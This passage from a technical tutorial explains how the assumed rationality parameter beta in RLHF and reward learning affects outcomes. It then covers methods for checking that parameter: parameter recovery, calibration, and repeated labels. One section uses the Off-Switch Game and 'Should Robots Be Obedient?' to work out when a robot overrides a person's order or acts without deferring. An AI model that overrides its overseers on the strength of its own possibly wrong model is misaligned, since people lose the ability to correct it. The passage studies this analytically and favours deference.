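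An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy within the same KL budget, without fitting a reward function. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound in the table, with or without the KL constraint. These results are for worst cases on a single prompt with unlimited data, and typical losses could be far smaller. But they mean that a high β, which helps when annotators share a reward, can make choices less informative about the strength of preferences when annotators' rewards differ.

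### When a system should defer to a person

An assumed β also affects whether a system should let a person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) analyse this in *The Off-Switch Game*, where a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot is unsure of u, the action's value to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

A perfectly rational person approves the action only when u is positive. Deferring to such a person is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure of the sign of u. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has to compare their reliability with its own confidence.

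Suppose the value u of the robot's action is 1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.5 on average, and deferring to a perfectly rational person is worth 0.75. A person who follows the logit rule with β = 2 judges correctly 88% of the time, which makes deferring worth 0.63. With β = 0.5 the person is right only 62% of the time, and deferring is worth 0.37. Acting and deferring are worth the same at β ≈ 1.1, where the person is right 75% of the time, as often as acting is the right choice. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 for someone with β = 2 will therefore act without deferring, even though deferring is worth more.

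The error model matters as much as the value of β. If the robot's action is worth 1 with probability 95% and −10 otherwise, acting without asking is worth 0.45 on average. Under the logit model with β = 0.5, the person approves a good action only 62% of the time but stops a disastrous one 99% of the time, so deferring is worth 0.59. If the person instead errs 38% of the time whatever the stakes, deferring is worth only 0.40, and the robot does better to act. A designer who relies on a noisy person to catch disasters is therefore assuming that errors become rare when the options differ greatly in value. Trembles and hard-to-compare options both make that assumption less safe.

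A wrong value for β sometimes has no effect on the robot's decision. This happens when the robot uses the same wrong value, b, both to learn u from a person's choices and to predict that person's approval. Its estimate of u is off by the factor β/b, but b times that estimate is still βu, so it predicts the right approval rates. The estimated values of acting and deferring are then off by the same factor, so the comparison between them comes out the same.

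The cancellation fails when the decision also depends on something that wasn't learned from the choices, such as a penalty for interrupting someone. In the example with β = 2, deferring gains 0.13, so the robot should defer if the penalty is 0.1. A robot that assumed b = 4 would have learned values half as large and would expect a gain of only 0.07, so it would go ahead without deferring.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to a series of orders in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* Their robot uses a person's past orders to infer what they want, and can disobey the latest order. They show that when the person is not perfectly rational, such a robot can do better than one that always obeys. They also examine how its performance degrades when it is wrong about which features the person cares about or how rational the person is. They suggest that robots should decide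 when to obey but err towards obedience.

For example, suppose a robot's earlier evidence favours option A at 4 to 1, and the person orders B. The better option is worth 1 more than the other. If the robot assumes β = 1, the order multiplies the odds of B by 2.7, which is less than 4, so the robot overrides it. If it assumes β = 2, the factor is 7.4 and the robot obeys. When the true β is 1, obeying is a mistake that loses 0.2 in value on average. But this result depends on the robot's 4 to 1 odds, which could be badly wrong if its model leaves out something the person cares about.

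Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, but it may be safer when a robot with an unreliable model is deciding whether to obey, because it leaves more decisions to the person. The robot would still learn too much from each order, so a designer might reasonably use a higher β for deciding whether to obey than for inferring what the person wants.

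## Checking an estimate before relying on it

A wrong β can reverse a ranking or leave a policy too free to exploit its reward model, so an estimate is worth testing before use. Developers can run the test that takes the least effort before collecting any labels.

### Parameter recovery

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for researchers who fit models to people's choices, describes how to check whether a fitting method can recover β. The researcher picks a value of β, simulates choices using that value, fits the model to those choices, and sees whether the same β comes back. The researcher then repeats this for other values and plots the recovered values against the true ones. They should match closely, with no tendency to come out too high or too low. If they don't, either the experiment is too small or the code has a bug, which is fairly likely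 according to the guide.

The simulation should use the planned number of people and pairs, with realistic reward gaps. The table shows the resulting estimates for one annotator with β = 1 who judges 100 pairs, all with the same known reward gap.

| Reward gap | Accuracy | Middle 90% of recovered β values | Simulations with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | −2.4 to 4.5 | almost none |
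| 0.5 | 62% | 0.3 to 1.7 | almost none |
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 to 1.4 | almost none |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.8 to 1.3 | almost none |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.8 to infinity | 51% |

*Recovery of β from 100 choices when the true value is 1.*

Near ties are poor for estimating β because β hardly affects accuracy on them. At a gap of 0.1, doubling β raises accuracy only from 52% to 55%, which is less than the sampling error with 100 choices. At a gap of 5, about half of the simulated annotators make no mistakes, so their maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite, while a single mistake brings it down to 0.92. As in the earlier standard error calculation, each label adds Δ² · p(1 − p) to the information about β, where Δ is the gap and p is the probability of a correct choice, so near ties and very easy pairs both add little.

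The best gap depends on β, which the researcher doesn't know yet. If the annotator's β were 3, a set of 100 pairs with gaps of 2.4 would produce no mistakes 93% of the time. It is safer to spread the gaps, perhaps from 0.5 to 5, and to run the simulation for several values of β.

Pairs chosen to train a reward model may be poor for checking an estimate of β. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects comparisons by how much information they carry about the reward. For a single unknown reward gap, that information is β² · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one option over the other. It is greatest when the two options have equal reward, but a label on such a pair carries no information about β.

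Recovery also shows whether a study can detect a difference between groups. Suppose one group has β = 1 and another has β = 1.5, and each supplies 100 labels at a gap of 1. A standard test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 370 labels from each group.

Simulated choosers should be about as noisy as real people. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) matches the two on a task in which people pick the odd one out of three items. The researchers estimated from repeated questions that even a perfect model could predict only 67.8% of people's choices, then adjusted the temperature of their simulated choosers to match.

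A researcher can recover the correct β from simulated choices even if the logit model is wrong about real people, because the simulated people follow that model by construction. A researcher who suspects that people tremble, meaning that they sometimes choose at random, should also simulate people who do this, fit the plain logit model to their choices, and check how far the estimated β is from the value used in the simulation.

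### Calibration on held-out comparisons

Once the model has been fitted to real choices, the next step is to check whether it predicts the right probabilities for choices it has not seen. This involves grouping held-out comparisons by the predicted probability that the annotator picks the higher-scoring answer, then calculating how often annotators actually picked it in each group. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group. *RewardUQ* (2026) applies this measure to reward models.

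Suppose the model predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time in 600 comparisons and 90% of the time in another 400, but they actually do so 66% and 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10, or 6.4 percentage points. The model is overconfident, because both observed rates are closer to 50% than it predicted. If observed rates matched the predictions for close pairs but levelled off at, say, 93% for easy ones, a tremble would be a more likely explanation.

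Temperature scaling corrects general overconfidence by dividing every score gap by one number, T, chosen to make the held-out labels as probable as possible. In this example T is about 1.5, and the predictions become 64% and 81%. This is the same calculation as estimating β while treating the reward model's score gaps as known, so β here is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, in the reward model's units. That figure doesn't describe the annotators alone, because T also corrects for the overly large gaps that a reward model produces when it overfits its training data.

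The temperature T has to be tested on comparisons that weren't used to choose it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a temperature for each reward model on 11,026 pairs and tests it on 11,535 other pairs with different prompts.

Temperature scaling improves a model's probabilities but doesn't change its decisions, because dividing the scores by T preserves their order. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that the general-purpose ones needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of roughly three to six, but they still made the same mistakes.

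Good calibration does not confirm the absolute value of β either, since the predictions depend only on its product with the rewards.

The labels should be individual votes, because keeping only the majority's choice hides the noise and inflates the fitted β. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that a classifier is badly calibrated if it is highly confident where people are evenly split, even when it agrees with the majority.

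Averages can also hide opposite errors. Suppose the model predicts that annotators will pick the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time for a set of pairs. Half of the labels come from annotators who do so 95% of the time, and half from annotators who do so 65% of the time. The overall rate is 80%, so the calibration error is zero, even though the model is off by 15 percentage points for every annotator. Plotting a separate calibration curve for each group reveals these errors. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) also fits a separate temperature for each group of annotators with shared values, though a group's temperature may partly reflect how strongly its members feel.

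Developers should also fit separate curves for different kinds of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same score can mean different things for coding and creative writing, which a single fit cannot capture. It also warns that a fit goes out of date as the policy trains, because the policy's answers and their scores change. Developers therefore need some fresh labels on the current policy's answers.

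Many developers check only the reward model's accuracy, which is a poor test of a noise estimate. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Random swaps shrink the gaps but don't change which answer most labels favour until they reach half of the labels.

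### Repeating comparisons with the same people

Having annotators label some pairs twice tests the fitted model and helps separate noise from stable disagreement between annotators. If the model predicts an 80% chance of choosing the higher-reward option in every pair, and annotators are alike, someone who sees the same pair again should make the same choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A much higher rate would mean that much of the supposed noise is disagreement between people, or that annotators remember their earlier answers.

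Few papers report how often the same person makes the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few pairs the difference could be chance. They could also answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so forced choices would probably have agreed more often.

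The researchers then tested their reward models only on the "much better" pairs. That is a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but a β estimated from such pairs would overstate how reliable annotators are on close calls.

Ratings are also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person rated the harmfulness of two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 15 points out of 100 in 29% of cases. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Less consistent annotators also rated content 13 points less harmful on average, which symmetric noise would not explain.

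Rates of agreement between different people are easier to find. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each pair of research reports. Annotators for *ReFigBench* (2026) compared scientific figures that AI systems had rebuilt in PowerPoint, and annotators for *TaP* (2025) compared answers from two language models. Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, an older public dataset, and checked their choices against the existing labels.

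| Source | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | 300 | nearly 80% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 5,651 | 71.4% |
| *ReFigBench* | 154 | 59.1% |
| Wu, against existing labels | from 50 people | 56.1% |

*Agreement between different people in recent preference data.*

The study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate between experts as a practical upper limit on how well a model can predict their choices, but the limit could be higher. If all the pairs were equally hard and the experts were interchangeable, each expert would pick the more popular report 83% of the time, so a model that always picked that report would predict 83% of their choices. The limit is 71.4% only if experts always agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. In *ReFigBench*, an automated judge matched people's definite preferences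 72.4% of the time, well above the rate at which annotators matched each other.

How a project handles ties can change these rates a lot. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that five people agreed only moderately on 120 pairs of answers, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But in 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. Assuming each side was equally popular, two people who both picked a side agreed about 84% of the time. The researchers had also dropped a sixth person who agreed less with the others, which raises the figures.

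The response format matters too. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge Chinese paintings both by choosing between pairs and by giving ratings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when built from choices (0.80) than from ratings (0.70), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Asking annotators to confirm or explain an earlier choice does not replace having them make the same comparison again. Wu sometimes showed people the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps.

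Asking annotators the same question again can also be a better check than comparing their answers with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* finds that this is especially true when preferences are close to evenly split. On such a pair, whether an annotator agrees with an expert is weak evidence of whether they were careful, but a careful annotator should usually repeat their own choice.

### Finding out which decisions depend on β

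These checks usually leave a range of plausible values for β. The last step is to refit the reward at several values in that range, use each refitted reward to select outputs or train a policy, and list the decisions that change. Some decisions cannot change. For example, if one β applies to every label and there is no prior, best-of-n selection picks the same answers at any positive β.

When a decision weighs the learned reward against an outside cost, the developer can calculate the break-even value of β, at which the two are equal. Suppose a calibration task puts β between 0.7 and 1.4, and the developer is deciding whether to make an upgrade. The upgrade's value to users is the log-odds that they prefer it, divided by β, and its cost is in the same units.

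| Upgrade | Users who prefer it | Value if β = 0.7 | Value if β = 1.4 | Cost | Break-even β | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer layout | 73% | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Adopt |
| Longer answers | 73% | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Depends on β |
| Extra fact-check | 62% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Reject |

*Three decisions across a plausible range of β.*

Only the decision about longer answers would justify paying for a better estimate of β.

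For a trained policy, the developer can keep κ fixed, retrain at both ends of the range, and have people or a separate judge compare the results. The developer can't use the refitted reward models to evaluate the policies trained on them. When Wu used a reward model trained on half-swapped labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the chosen answers' scores kept rising with the number of candidates, but their scores under a model trained on the original labels did not improve.

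Accuracy on held-out pairs won't show the difference either. Raj's corrections to people's rating scales left accuracy unchanged. But in a reinforcement-learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the policy's KL divergence reached 1, while the corrected reward did not.

Zhao and colleagues give a good example of how to report this kind of check. They converted the experts' choices into scores with two different statistical methods, and 98.5% of the resulting pairwise decisions were the same. Both methods fixed the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without those anchors, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

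### Choosing how to model the noise

Sometimes no value of β is good enough. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. People choose A over each alternative more often than not, but if all three pairs are equally common, the logit model ranks B first because people choose B most often overall. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this can happen when the difference between B and C is easy to notice and A's advantages are hard to notice.

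Xing also describes a test for such problems. It measures the share of variation in the log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, then compares this with the share in votes simulated from the best-fitting logit model. In 15,001 votes from LM Arena, the share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations (p = 0.008). The logit model therefore fails slightly on these votes, possibly because they pool different prompts and voters.

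Assuming a low β is cautious only when something fixes the scale of the rewards. Otherwise, it inflates the learned rewards, which weakens the KL penalty relative to them at a fixed κ.

| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Calibration is similar across annotators and prompt types, and no important decision changes over the plausible range | Use a single β |
| Some annotators contradict themselves more often than others on the same pairs | Fit a β for each annotator, shrinking estimates that rest on few labels towards the average |
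| Annotators contradict each other but rarely themselves | Model their tastes separately, not their noise |
| Annotators are reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others | Fit a β for each kind of prompt, and compare some answers across kinds to put the rewards on one scale |
| β remains uncertain, and a known reward or a fixed size prevents the learned reward from rescaling | Use a value near the low end of the plausible range |
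| Mistakes persist on pairs with very large gaps | Add a tremble to the logit model |
| Choices form cycles that sampling error can't explain | Split the data by prompt type or annotator, and if the cycles remain, use a method that doesn't need a reward function |
| Most annotators make the same mistake | Replace the logit model with one that includes the bias, or get labels from people who don't share it |
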